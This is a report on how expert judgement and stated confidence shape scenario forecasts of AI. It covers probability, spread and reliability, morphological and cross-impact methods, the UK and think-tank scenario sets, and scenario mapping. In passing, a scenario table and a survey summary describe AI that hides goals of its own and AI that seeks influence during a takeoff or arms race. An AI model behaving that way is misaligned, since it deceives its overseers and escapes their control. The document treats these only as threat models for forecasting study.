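# Expert judgement and confidence in scenario forecasts of AI

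## What a scenario forecast is and where judgement enters it

A scenario forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) describes how the technology might develop as a sequence of events, usually with dates and sometimes with probabilities. For example, AI systems might take over most of the programming at the leading AI companies, research might then speed up, governments might intervene, and within some years machines might do most paid work at least as well as people. Because such a sequence can't be measured, forecasters use judgement to decide which events to include, how one leads to another and when each happens. Those decisions largely determine how certain the forecast looks. People who make and use scenario forecasts disagree about how much to trust this judgement.

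### Scenarios, forecasts and maps

The word "scenario" comes from the theatre. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) retells the story of how it entered the study of the future. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the American research organisation RAND, needed a name for his hypothetical stories about war, and the humorist Leo Rosten suggested "scenario" because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough. In 1967 Kahn and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as "hypothetical sequences of events".

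Writers later defined "scenario" in many ways. Spaniol and Rowland searched the literature on scenario planning for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", found 405 passages, kept the 77 that defined the term, and built a composite definition from the most common words. It describes a scenario as a story about a possible and plausible future, shaped by forces outside its writers' control, and belonging to a set of meaningfully different scenarios. Most of their texts came from a single tradition, intuitive logics, which emphasizes plausibility, so the composite's emphasis on it may partly reflect the sample. Some well-known AI scenarios also don't meet the last condition, because their writers publish only one main storyline. This report could use a looser definition, "a described course of events leading to a possible future", which covers scenarios published alone as well as those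 published in sets.

A forecast claims more than a scenario does. *Futures Studies as Human and Social Activity* gives the engineer Erich Jantsch's 1967 definition of forecasting as a "probabilistic statement, on a relatively high level of confidence about the future". An author can write a scenario in which a government nationalises its AI companies just by showing how it could happen, but to forecast it, the author has to say how likely it is, or at least that it is more likely than the alternatives.

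A scenario map shows many scenarios as a network. Each node is a scenario or a technology, and each arrow runs from one node to another that it leads to or makes possible. For example, a node for dependable AI programmers might have an arrow to a node for automated AI research, which in turn has arrows to several end states. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, credits Ross Gruetzemacher with proposing a family of such techniques for AI. One of them, judgmental distillation mapping, also adds experts' probabilities and dates to the map.

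The practitioner is the person or team who builds the scenarios, chooses the method and combines the experts' answers. An expert is someone whose judgement the practitioner asks for, such as a machine-learning researcher who gives a date for automated programming. Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* instead uses "practitioners" for the people who take part in a planning exercise. *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical intuitive-logics workshop, in which an organisation's senior managers develop the scenarios and practitioners from outside run the process. In more elaborate versions, the practitioners also bring in "remarkable people", whose expert or unconventional views are meant to unsettle the group. In AI forecasting, one small team may fill both roles, so the same people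 frame the questions and answer them.

### What "confidence" can mean

A reader who asks how confident a forecast is may have any of three quantities in mind.

A stated probability is the chance that a forecast gives to an outcome. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023 about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines outperform humans at every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median date was 2047, meaning that the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent probability of reaching that point by then.

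Spread is how wide a range of dates or values a forecast allows. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) presents a survey in which experts estimated when five scenarios of AI transforming society, from milder to more extreme, would occur. The combined forecast had earlier dates and a narrower range of years for the milder scenarios than for the extreme ones.

Reliability is how far an estimate deserves trust. Sarma and colleagues note that the framing of a survey question can shift the estimate by ten to fifteen years even when the definition of the target stays the same, and that the median moved 13 years earlier between two surveys only one year apart. Neither fact is apparent from the figure "50 per cent by 2047", and both are reasons to rely on it only lightly.

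A forecast can be high in one of these and low in another. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is equally likely to arrive in each of the hundred years from 2027 to 2126. Her spread is wide, but she gives a 94 per cent chance that the event arrives by the end of 2120. Another forecaster may think the event will come in 2031 or 2032 if it comes at all, but give it only one chance in ten of coming. His spread is narrow and his stated probability is low. Two forecasts can also state the same probability and differ in reliability. An even chance on a fair coin is based on long experience with coins, but someone who has never thought about a question can also give an even chance with no basis for it.

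Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, measured how unreliable stated probabilities can be. He analysed more than 60,000 assessments of uncertainty by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, or judging false things to be true. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly, so at least some of their error came from habit. These assessments were not forecasts of AI, and Friedman could score them because the questions had known answers, so the result does not carry over directly to AI scenarios.

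Intelligence agencies have tried to separate likelihood from confidence in their written assessments. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, distinguish the probability that a judgement is true from the confidence analysts have in drawing it. They divide that confidence into dimensions that include the reliability of the available evidence and the range of reasonable opinion. Similarly, under *ICD 203*, the standard for analytic writing from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American agencies, analysts should explain both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgement. Even so, the National Intelligence University reports that when an assessment put likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, senior officials asked questions that showed confusion. No comparable standard binds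 people who forecast AI, and readers often have to work out for themselves how much confidence lies behind a forecast.

### The five choices

Every scenario forecast contains five choices, whether or not the practitioner writes them down. Changing any one of them can change the result, even if the data stay the same.

Forecasters have to leave some things out of a scenario. *Forecasting Transformative AI* defends doing so deliberately, because experts who work on narrow systems may be able to estimate when the technologies they know will arrive without having to imagine AI that speeds up its own development, a state effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, or a sudden change in the cost of computing. That is a sensible division of labour, but an event that nobody includes is in effect given a probability of zero, and any of those three could move the dates by years.

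Judgement also enters in choosing which end states the forecast allows. Besides high-level machine intelligence, Grace and colleagues asked about the full automation of labour, which requires employers to actually put the machines to work. In the same survey, the median date for full automation was 2116, 69 years later than for high-level machine intelligence. The list of end states also limits which futures the forecast can include. A practitioner who allows only artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define roughly as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, leaves out a world transformed by many narrower AI services together. The 2019 survey included scenarios of both sorts.

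The order and dependence of events take more explaining, because they rest on conditional probability, the chance of one event given that another has happened. The rule for two events A and B is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Let A be "AI automates programming by 2032" and B "AI automates AI research by 2032", and suppose a practitioner gives each a 50 per cent chance. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. If B happens in nine out of ten of the futures in which A happens, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 per cent. The chance of the whole scenario nearly doubles, even though the forecasts for A and B stay the same. The order of events affects the forecast dates in a similar way. Two developments that take four years each will take eight years in total if the second has to wait for the first, but four if they can run side by side.

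Dates can come from experts' answers, from a trend the practitioner extends, or from a calculation, and the choice of source affects the result. At the start of 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, prediction markets and models that project from computing power and investment gave central estimates in the 2030s, well before the survey's estimate of 2047, although some of that gap comes from different definitions of the target. Within a single storyline, the early dates matter most because later events usually depend on earlier ones, so a three-year delay in the first step tends to delay everything after it.

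The last choice is how much weight to give each scenario, method or expert in the final figure. If one scenario implies an 80 per cent chance of AGI by 2035 and another implies 10 per cent, equal weights give a combined chance of 45 per cent. A practitioner who thinks the slower scenario is three times as likely as the faster one gets 27.5 per cent. Publishing only one storyline also implicitly gives it more weight, since readers see that future worked out in full and the others hardly at all.

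### Three schools of scenario technique

Practitioners worked on these choices long before anyone applied them to AI. Wright and colleagues trace the codified methods to RAND in the 1950s. *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) is the source of the usual division of later work into three schools. The first, intuitive logics, grew out of Kahn's work, and Pierre Wack made it famous at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s. A group writes several contrasting stories about forces beyond its control and checks that the causes and effects in each are plausible, but doesn't assign probabilities to the stories. The second, probabilistic modified trends, began at RAND in the 1960s and covers two quantitative techniques. In trend-impact analysis, practitioners extend a historical trend and then adjust it for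 events that might change it. In cross-impact analysis, they work out how one event would change the probability of others. The third school, La Prospective, is French. The philosopher Gaston Berger revived the word in a 1957 article, and many formal methods followed in the 1960s and 1970s, according to a history of the field by Futuribles, a French foresight association. Practitioners of La Prospective often describe a desirable future and ask how to reach it.

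Crawford sums up the schools as based on plausibility, probability and preference, but they overlap. Wright and colleagues say that La Prospective develops single "normative" scenarios of an ideal future and also, like probabilistic modified trends, looks for the most probable one. Bradfield and colleagues repeat another writer's description of the whole field as "methodological chaos", but Spaniol and Rowland compared definitions of a scenario and think the supposed confusion over what the term means has been exaggerated.

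### Why AI forecasts lean on judgement

A weather forecaster can compare today's conditions with thousands of earlier days, but nobody has a record of earlier societies that built AGI. How the nearest analogies, such as electrification or the industrial revolution, differ from AGI is itself a matter of opinion. Sarma and colleagues do find a real predictive signal in the growth of computing power, in investment flows, and in scaling laws, the regular relation between the resources used to train a model and its performance. But no trend in computing power shows how much of it a machine needs to do a lawyer's job. A person has to judge that, and the scenario's end state usually depends on the judgement.

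Past forecasts give little help in deciding whose judgement to prefer. Forecasters are usually tested on calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70 per cent to each of a hundred events, about seventy should occur. A forecast of AGI by 2047 concerns a single event two decades away, which is too little to measure calibration. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field, together with benchmarks that often saturate within two years of release and a shortage of independent checks on influential models. (Language models drafted most of their study, and human researchers directed the work and checked the facts.) They also note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates and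 risks. Differing definitions explain only some of this disagreement.

They do find it encouraging that surveys, markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates, because they think agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. But agreement strengthens it only to the extent that the methods are independent. Survey respondents, traders and modellers all watch the same AI systems come out, and probably read one another too.

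There are four competing views of what to do with so little evidence. Practitioners of intuitive logics leave probabilities out and ask what an organisation should be ready for. Sarma and colleagues come close to this when they advise planners to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios and not to optimise around a single date. Gruetzemacher builds the probabilities into a map, so that experts judge the parts and a calculation combines them. In AI 2027, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote one detailed, dated storyline and supported it with a model of the timing. Sceptics doubt that any of these methods supports the confidence its users state, because a practitioner who made a few different but equally reasonable choices would have arrived at a different future.

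## Scenarios without probabilities

Governments and think tanks that publish AI scenarios often decline to say how likely each one is. For example, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five scenarios for British policymakers, excludes estimates of likelihood from its scope. There are good arguments for leaving them out, besides the difficulty of producing them.

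### The case for leaving out the odds

One argument against giving scenarios probabilities is that they overlap. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, or to start in one and move into another. If 2030 brings the slow technical progress of one scenario and the international rivalry of another, nobody will be able to say which came true, so a 30 per cent chance attached to either would have no clear meaning.

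The scenarios also leave out any intervention by the UK government, so that officials can use them to test policies. Assigning a probability would require guessing what those officials will do. An official who read that mass unemployment had a 40 per cent chance wouldn't know whether the figure allowed for her retraining scheme. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point in their 2026 study for RAND, where they argue that a forecast giving an event a 20 per cent chance gives a decision-maker little information about whether a particular action would change that chance.

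Sarma and colleagues compare preparing for advanced AI with defence planning. The United States needs plans for a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 even if the chance of one looks low, and defence planners prepare without first agreeing on the odds. On this view, a scenario deserves attention if it is plausible, would matter a great deal and is one that existing plans don't adequately address. They also warn against building plans around futures that seem comfortable and probable, which a list of probabilities might encourage. They suggest that planners agree in advance on observations that would make them reassess, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks on their own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. They still see some use for probabilities, since they also want forecasts of how different investment or diplomacy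 would change the dates.

The case for scenarios without probabilities is most convincing when one plan works in all of them. The Government Office for Science asks policy teams to test a plan against all five of its scenarios, note where it fails and look for actions that keep recurring. If a ministry finds that it needs stronger defences against cyberattacks in every scenario, it can start work at once, and officials can approve the same budget even if they disagree about how fast AI will advance.

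### Five futures from 32 combinations

Even when scenarios have no probabilities, someone has to choose the uncertainties and discard most combinations of them. For its original 2023 scenarios, the Government Office for Science chose five factors it considered both very important and very uncertain: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. More than 70 experts contributed to the process. Each factor had two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other and removed the combinations it found implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

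In 2026 the office reviewed the factors with the science ministry and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. It kept them largely as they were, but after comments from peer reviewers it made job losses and AI adoption separate factors, bringing the total to six. It also rewrote all the narratives and added one with entirely new themes, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities.

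| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Limited adoption, job losses in certain sectors, most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Many companies and countries compete, freely downloadable models nearly match the best, misuse spreads |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | People stay involved in most tasks, allies share safety standards, the economy booms |
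| Transformation Economy | Continues | AI displaces many office workers, and much of the profit leaves the UK |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work and hides goals of its own during an arms race |

These choices involve judgements about likelihood. The team scored each factor from 1 to 5, but a 1 for capability still means systems substantially better than those of 2026, so no scenario describes a halt in progress. The team also generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, although it accepts that law or public distrust could limit adoption.

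Some of the findings affect how likely a scenario seems. For example, the office expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated towards 2030, but in Open Frontier many companies and nations compete at that level. A reader who accepts this finding has a reason to give Open Frontier less weight than the other four scenarios, even though the office never states a probability for it.

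### General morphological analysis

The Government Office for Science narrowed down the 32 combinations using workshops and general morphological analysis, a method for working out which combinations of many factors could occur together. The practitioner first divides the problem into dimensions, the separate ways in which futures can differ, such as how fast AI advances or who controls it. Each dimension gets a short list of conditions, such as slow, moderate and fast, and a combination takes one condition from every dimension. The practitioner then checks each pair of conditions from different dimensions and rejects the pairs that could not hold in the same future. The practitioner drops any combination that contains a rejected pair, then selects or groups the rest to write up as scenarios.

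Suppose there are 14 dimensions with three conditions each. They produce 3¹⁴ = 4,782,969 combinations, far too many to examine one by one, so the practitioner judges pairs of conditions instead. The dimensions form 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 pairs, each containing 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of conditions, which makes 91 × 9 = 819 judgements. Rejecting a single pair of conditions, say fast progress with control spread among many developers, removes every combination that contains both. The other twelve dimensions can still vary, so that one judgement removes 3¹² = 531,441 combinations, a ninth of the total. Seven rejections that share no dimensions leave 8⁷ = 2,097,152 combinations, fewer than half.

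Eliminating many futures at once makes the method practical, but one wrong rejection deletes more than half a million of them. Nobody is likely to notice the mistake, because the deleted futures never appear again. Comparing pairs also misses conflicts that arise only when three or more conditions are combined.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, dealt with some of these larger conflicts in the scenarios it published in July 2025. Its own team listed 25 parameters that could change major policy or investment decisions, then kept nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible. Each was a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI could speed up AI research at least threefold or whether one developer was a year ahead of all its competitors. The nine questions give 512 possible combinations of answers.

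The team discarded some pairs and triplets of answers. It considered an arms race between the United States and China unrealistic without automated AI research, because AI would then be less likely to become a national security priority. It excluded worlds with neither automated research nor a reliable way to align very capable AI with its developers' goals, because the lack of such a method matters less when AI is weaker. It also left out worlds with powerful open models but no large-scale misuse. The team said it didn't consider this combination unlikely, but scenarios with misuse were more relevant to policy and it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

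The team rejected the triplet that combined a clear front-runner, an American lead over China of less than a year, and no international safety agreement. It reasoned that a company couldn't be a year ahead of everyone if the American lead was less than a year. Taken literally, though, "less than a year ahead" includes being behind, so the rule also excludes worlds without an agreement in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone else.

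Applied strictly, these four exclusions would leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team narrowed the rest down mostly by grouping similar worlds, first into ten narratives and eventually into five scenarios: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, with alternative endings. Twenty outside experts, none directly affiliated with industry, commented on the drafts. Their comments led the team to add an ending to Arms Race in which the rivalry lasts for years without open war. The experts included Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, whom Sarma and colleagues also thank for feedback. Similarities between scenario projects are therefore weaker evidence than if separate groups had arrived at them.

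The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to consider each future and the decisions leading to it. Its figures still allow some comparison with outside forecasts. The centre estimated how AI would score in each scenario on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which 1 matches a strong reference solution. For the end of 2025, its estimate in Take-off, the fastest scenario, was 1.21, the same as the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters there therefore saw roughly an even chance that AI would score higher than in Take-off.

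Sarma and colleagues chose the main questions on which forecasters disagree, including whether current methods can scale to AGI and how quickly AI will spread through the economy, and described three typical sets of answers. Because they endorse no particular scenario, they had no large set of combinations to narrow down. They considered a long stagnation plausible but didn't develop it in detail.

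### Adding ratings to the combinations

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, applied morphological analysis to advanced AI and asked experts to rate the parts of the analysis. They chose 14 dimensions, including the date of arrival, the speed of the transition, competition between countries, and governance. They count 47 conditions in the text, but their list and their total of 15,116,544 combinations both imply 46.

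The researchers looked for respondents at universities, AI companies and organisations that study emerging risks, and also through online forums on AI alignment and conferences on existential risk. They received 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact, possibly because some respondents found the impact questions hard to answer with confidence. Ratings from people who reported having only basic knowledge varied much more than those from other respondents. Recruiting through groups already concerned about AI risk may have biased the results towards greater concern.

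On a scale from 0 to 1, respondents gave the highest average impact rating, 0.88, to a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. An AI arms race scored 0.86, and AI systems that seek influence scored 0.84. Respondents rated the likelihood of a fast takeoff at only 0.45, against 0.55 for each of two more moderate transitions. The highest likelihood rating was 0.78, for the first advanced AI coming from the United States, Europe or their close allies. Kilian and colleagues concluded that belief in a sudden takeoff controlled by a single institution had declined since earlier surveys, although differences between the samples could account for some of the change.

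The researchers write some of these ratings as percentages, but they can't be probabilities. Respondents gave 0.42 to high-level AI arriving within 20 years, 0.66 to its arriving in 20 to 40 years, and 0.43 to a longer wait. These add up to 1.51, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1. The periods overlap by a few years, but that is unlikely to explain so large an excess. A better explanation is that the researchers asked people to rate each condition independently.

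Another problem is that the study averages the ratings of a scenario's conditions, so adding a condition can make the scenario look more likely. Human-level AI had a likelihood rating of 0.51 and a competitive transition 0.55, so the researchers gave the pair 0.53. If the ratings were probabilities, the chance of both could be no higher than 0.51, and it would be about 0.28 if the two were independent.

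In a conventional morphological analysis, a group considers whether each pair of conditions can coexist. In this study, the respondents rated single conditions, and the researchers removed inconsistent pairs themselves. They report that 1,120 pairs remained, but 46 conditions in 14 dimensions allow only 981 distinct pairs across dimensions, so it is hard to tell how many pairs this check removed. An algorithm then sorted the pairs by their scores into four groups, a number the researchers had to choose.

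Kilian and colleagues turned the groups into four futures. In Balancing Act, AI advances slowly and reaches a high level only after about 2062. In Accelerating Change, technology moves faster than institutions can manage, and large companies gain power at the expense of states. In Shadow Intelligent Networks, advanced abilities emerge from many connected AI agents. In Emergence, a fast takeoff happens outside the West before 2042. They present these futures as an exploration of what is plausible and acknowledge that experts have a poor record of predicting AI. The study is useful for that purpose, but planners shouldn't use it to estimate how likely each future is.

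### Cross-impact balance analysis

Cross-impact balance analysis takes more account of how factors influence one another. Experts choose the factors that matter, or descriptors, and list a few possible states for each. They then score how strongly each state of one descriptor promotes or hinders each state of another, from −3 to +3. To find how well a scenario z supports state l of descriptor j, the practitioner adds up the scores from all the other descriptors:

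θⱼ,ₗ(z) = Σ Cᵢ→ⱼ(zᵢ, l), summed over every descriptor i other than j.

Here zᵢ is the state of descriptor i in the scenario, and Cᵢ→ⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the score for that state's influence on state l of descriptor j. The scenario is consistent if every descriptor is in the state with the highest total score, with ties allowed.

Suppose experts decide that fast AI progress gives +3 to wide adoption and −3 to limited adoption, while strict regulation gives −1 to wide adoption and +1 to limited adoption. The totals are +2 for wide adoption and −2 for limited adoption, so a scenario with fast progress, strict regulation and limited adoption fails. It might survive morphological analysis, because each pair of conditions could coexist. The result depends on the exact scores. If fast progress gave only +1 and −1, both totals would be zero and either level of adoption would pass.

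A practitioner can test how much this matters by changing the scores. Ross and Ross (2026) did so for Germany's energy transition to 2050 in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*. Their model has 15 descriptors with three states each, which requires 1,890 scores, each with a confidence level from 1 to 5. They used a Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 runs. Each run drew new scores at random around the original ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 where confidence was highest and 1.5 where it was lowest. This uncertainty grew by half between 2025 and 2050. Each run also added random shocks and followed the system forward in five-year steps. Ross and Ross define a scenario's robustness as the share of runs in which it remains consistent.

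This tests the scores but keeps the same descriptors. A single language model played all five experts, so the scores and confidence levels came from one source. The arguments between its characters are a poor substitute for disagreement among people. The paper has not yet gone through peer review. Ross and Ross caution that a scenario can pass the consistency test and still not make sense as a story.

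The simulation also shows what share of runs reaches each outcome, such as a path to net-zero emissions. Ross and Ross suggest that modellers could use the results to weight families of scenarios. But the shares depend on the experts' scores and on how much the researchers let those scores vary. If 70 per cent of runs reach net zero, a reader could easily mistake that for a 70 per cent chance that Germany will.

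### Readers who supply their own odds

In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* the following year that policymakers can't judge how serious a danger is without some idea of its probability. If experts wouldn't estimate the odds, he argued, readers with less knowledge would do so instead.

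Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, two of the scenarios' authors, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in natural science rely on repeated measurement, which has no equivalent for the social and political developments that drive emissions. They said that experts' probabilities could therefore hide the uncertainty behind false precision. But the same year, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90 per cent probability that, without climate policy, the world would warm by 1.7 to 4.9 °C between 1990 and 2100.

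A reader who gives equal weight to the five British AI scenarios gets a 40 per cent chance that AI progress slows, 40 per cent that it continues and 20 per cent that it takes off. Those figures come from the number of scenarios in each category, and the team chose the scenarios for variety and balance. Adding a second take-off scenario would raise the chance of take-off to one in three without any new evidence about AI.

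These private odds matter when no plan works well in every scenario. Suppose a retraining scheme costs £1 billion and saves £4 billion if AI displaces workers on a large scale, but nothing otherwise. The scheme is worth funding if the chance of mass displacement is above 25 per cent. Mass displacement happens in two of the five scenarios, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, so an official who weights all five equally puts the chance at 40 per cent and funds the scheme, while a colleague who puts it at 10 per cent does not. Both have read the same document, but they can use it without stating the probabilities behind their decisions.

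Grübler and Nakićenović's reply is at least as strong for AI as it was for climate, because nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI by which to judge whose odds to trust. But their reply addresses whether experts can produce good probabilities, while Schneider's point was about what readers do without them. They could both be right, in which case a practitioner has to choose between publishing poor odds and leaving readers to invent odds that may be worse.

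Evidence about readers could settle whether scenarios do more harm with probabilities or without them. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its earlier scenarios widely, but that doesn't show what odds officials had in mind or whether their plans improved. Psychologists have studied how stories alter probability judgements, but the effect on people's plans matters here too. Researchers could randomly assign policymakers sets of scenarios that differ in how many involve a take-off, and show each set with expert probabilities to some readers and without them to others. They would then ask all the readers for their own odds and a plan for spending a fixed budget. If readers without expert probabilities gave a take-off higher odds when more of the scenarios involved one, and their spending followed, that would strongly support Schneider's objection. The case for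 leaving probabilities out would be stronger if those readers prepared for all the scenarios, while readers with expert probabilities did not prepare for the ones that looked unlikely.

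## Maps of scenarios with expert probabilities and dates

Some forecasters think they can publish well-founded odds on the future of AI by combining smaller expert judgements. They accept that nobody can say in one step how likely human-level AI is by 2040. But one expert may have a reasonable idea of when robots will handle unfamiliar objects, and another may know what that would make possible. The forecasters draw these judgements as a network and calculate the probabilities and dates of distant events from those of nearer ones.

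### The 2009 workshop

In 2009, 13 experts met in an early attempt to agree on a series of milestones leading from the AI of the time to human-level AI (HLAI), but they did not produce a network of any kind. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) reports that the organisers had picked people whose main research was on HLAI, but the participants agreed on very little and tended to argue for roadmaps that fitted their own research. The disappointed organisers later compared HLAI to the peak of a mountain range, with many routes up and no way for climbers to tell which is easiest until they reach the top.

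The workshop produced seven milestones, which the participants placed on a grid with individual mental development on one axis and social and cultural engagement on the other. The easier milestones included preschool learning and understanding a scene or story. The Wozniak test, in which a robot makes coffee in a stranger's house, was near the top, and a test of whether a machine can do ordinary human jobs was above it.

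Ten years later, Gruetzemacher and Paradice claimed that AI had arguably completed about half of this map, giving the figure as "up to 50%" in one place and "over 50%" in another. Most of it came from one milestone, learning to play video games in general, which covered 43.75 per cent of the grid because it spanned every level of mental development. Progress in language models supplied the rest. If they had counted milestones instead, video games would have contributed one out of seven, or about 14 per cent. They warned that it would be extreme to treat their percentages as a realistic measure of progress, and just as extreme to ignore them.

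Even a fair count would not have been enough to estimate a date. The grid had no arrows linking its items, so it didn't show whether progress in reading comprehension would help with the coffee test. It also didn't show whether the second half would take ten years, as the first half had, or fifty.

Gruetzemacher and Paradice attributed much of the failure to the method. Technology roadmapping is meant for a group that shares one goal and one path to it, and they recommended techniques that can represent many paths at once. With those techniques, the participants would not have had to agree on a single path, but they could still have given their own paths the highest probabilities and the earliest dates. A map that used those numbers would carry the bias into its results.

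### Networks of scenarios

A scenario map, as Gruetzemacher and Paradice use the term, has no fixed limit on the number of scenarios. Most traditional methods produce between two and eight.

In scenario network mapping, which Dennis List developed in the 2000s, each scenario is a short part of a longer path. About 20 people meet for several workshops and think of several hundred possible scenarios. They cut these down to the 30 to 50 they find plausible, then arrange them in a network that shows which could lead to which. Each scenario is complete in itself but can be divided into smaller ones. For example, "AI takes over programming" could be one step towards automated research, and the group could split it into separate scenarios for writing code, finding errors and deciding what to build. When something unexpected happens, they can add, move or remove a scenario without rewriting the rest.

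The technique doesn't produce probabilities, but a group that starts with 300 scenarios and keeps 40 has discarded 87 per cent of them before anyone asks how likely they are.

Fuzzy cognitive maps add numbers. The political scientist Robert Axelrod drew cognitive maps in the 1970s to show what people believed about causes and effects, and in the 1980s Bart Kosko made such maps computable. Each node has a level between 0 and 1, such as how strong public opposition to AI is. Each arrow has a weight between −1 and +1 for how strongly one node raises or lowers another. The practitioner sets starting levels and then updates them all together:

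xⱼ(t+1) = f(Σ wᵢⱼ xᵢ(t)), summed over every node i with an arrow to j.

Here xᵢ(t) is the level of node i at step t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the arrow from i to j. The function f converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. A common choice is f(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−λs)), where a larger λ makes the curve steeper. Some versions also add the node's own previous level to the sum. The practitioner repeats the update until the levels settle, although in some maps they cycle instead.

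Suppose investment in AI is at 0.8 and public opposition at 0.5, and their arrows to AI progress have weights of +0.9 and −0.4. The total is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.52. With λ = 1, progress moves to 0.63. With λ = 5, it moves to 0.93, although the experts' answers are the same. Neither figure is a probability, and the map's steps don't correspond to years. The map can show that stronger opposition would slow progress in this system, but not how likely human-level AI is by 2035.

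In *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher (2019) compares these techniques with his own new technique, judgmental distillation mapping. He rates the quantitative value of fuzzy cognitive maps as limited.

| Technique | Scenarios in the map | Uses numbers | Main weakness, in his view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario network mapping | 30 to 50 | No | Takes a long time and needs 15 to 20 experts |
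| Cognitive maps | 8 to 24 | No | Scenarios are weak and the method lacks rigour |
| Fuzzy cognitive maps | 8 to 18 | Yes | Numbers and expert judgement are of limited value |
| Judgmental distillation mapping | 6 to 30 | Yes | Needs many resources and a diverse group of experts |

### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis is older than any of these and uses probabilities, whereas the cross-impact balances in the previous section use scores for consistency. Experts first give each event a probability on its own, then say how that probability would change if each of the other events happened.

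Let A be "AI does most of the programming at the leading companies by 2030" and B "governments license the largest training runs by 2032". Suppose an expert gives A a 50 per cent chance and B a 40 per cent chance, but thinks that B would rise to 70 per cent if A happened. The rule that ties these numbers together is

P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A).

With the expert's figures, 0.4 = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × P(B given not A), so the chance of licensing without automated programming must be 10 per cent. She may be surprised by how low that is and want to change one of her answers. If she had said that A would raise B to 90 per cent, her answers would have contradicted each other, because 0.5 × 0.9 is 0.45, which is more than the 40 per cent she gave B overall. A contradiction like this can be easy to miss in a written story. She can find it with the formula, but she still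 has to decide which of the three numbers was wrong.

With more events, the practitioner runs a computer simulation. It takes one event, draws a random number to decide whether it happens, revises the odds of the remaining events accordingly, and moves on to the next. After thousands of runs, an event's revised probability is the share of runs in which it happened.

The number of questions grows quickly with the number of events. Ten events require 10 × 9 = 90 judgements about how one affects another, and a hundred require 9,900. Gruetzemacher mentions a commercial version, Interactive Cross-Impact Simulation, that relied on nearly 500 experts to maintain a database of about 100 possible events and 50 trend forecasts. Few AI forecasters could recruit that many people, so a practical map needs fewer nodes or arrows.

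### Judgmental distillation mapping

Gruetzemacher designed judgmental distillation mapping to produce probability distributions for the dates of many connected technologies. The name refers to how the practitioner reduces a large amount of material to one small map.

The process starts with historical data and the trends that follow from them, experts' existing opinions and forecasts, and scenarios from interviews, workshops or an earlier round. The practitioner breaks this material into pieces an expert can absorb and writes questions suited to each person. An expert might look at a chart that extends a trend into the future, say whether the extension is reasonable, and explain any objection. The practitioner may then pass that objection to other experts. Several rounds of interviews and questionnaires reduce the material to a map that would typically have six to twenty nodes.

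The first-order nodes are technologies close enough to forecast with ordinary methods, such as prediction markets or the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. The forecasts have to give probabilities for several dates, such as 10 per cent by 2028, 50 per cent by 2031 and 90 per cent by 2040, because a single best guess isn't enough for the later calculation.

Gruetzemacher doesn't think these methods can forecast the later nodes directly. Instead, experts judge which technologies lead to which, and how strongly. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a date for every first-order node and uses these links to get dates for the later ones, repeating this many times to produce a distribution of dates for each later node. The map can have several end states, such as human-level AI or a large collection of narrower AI services, so the practitioner doesn't need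 to decide in advance which one AI will reach.

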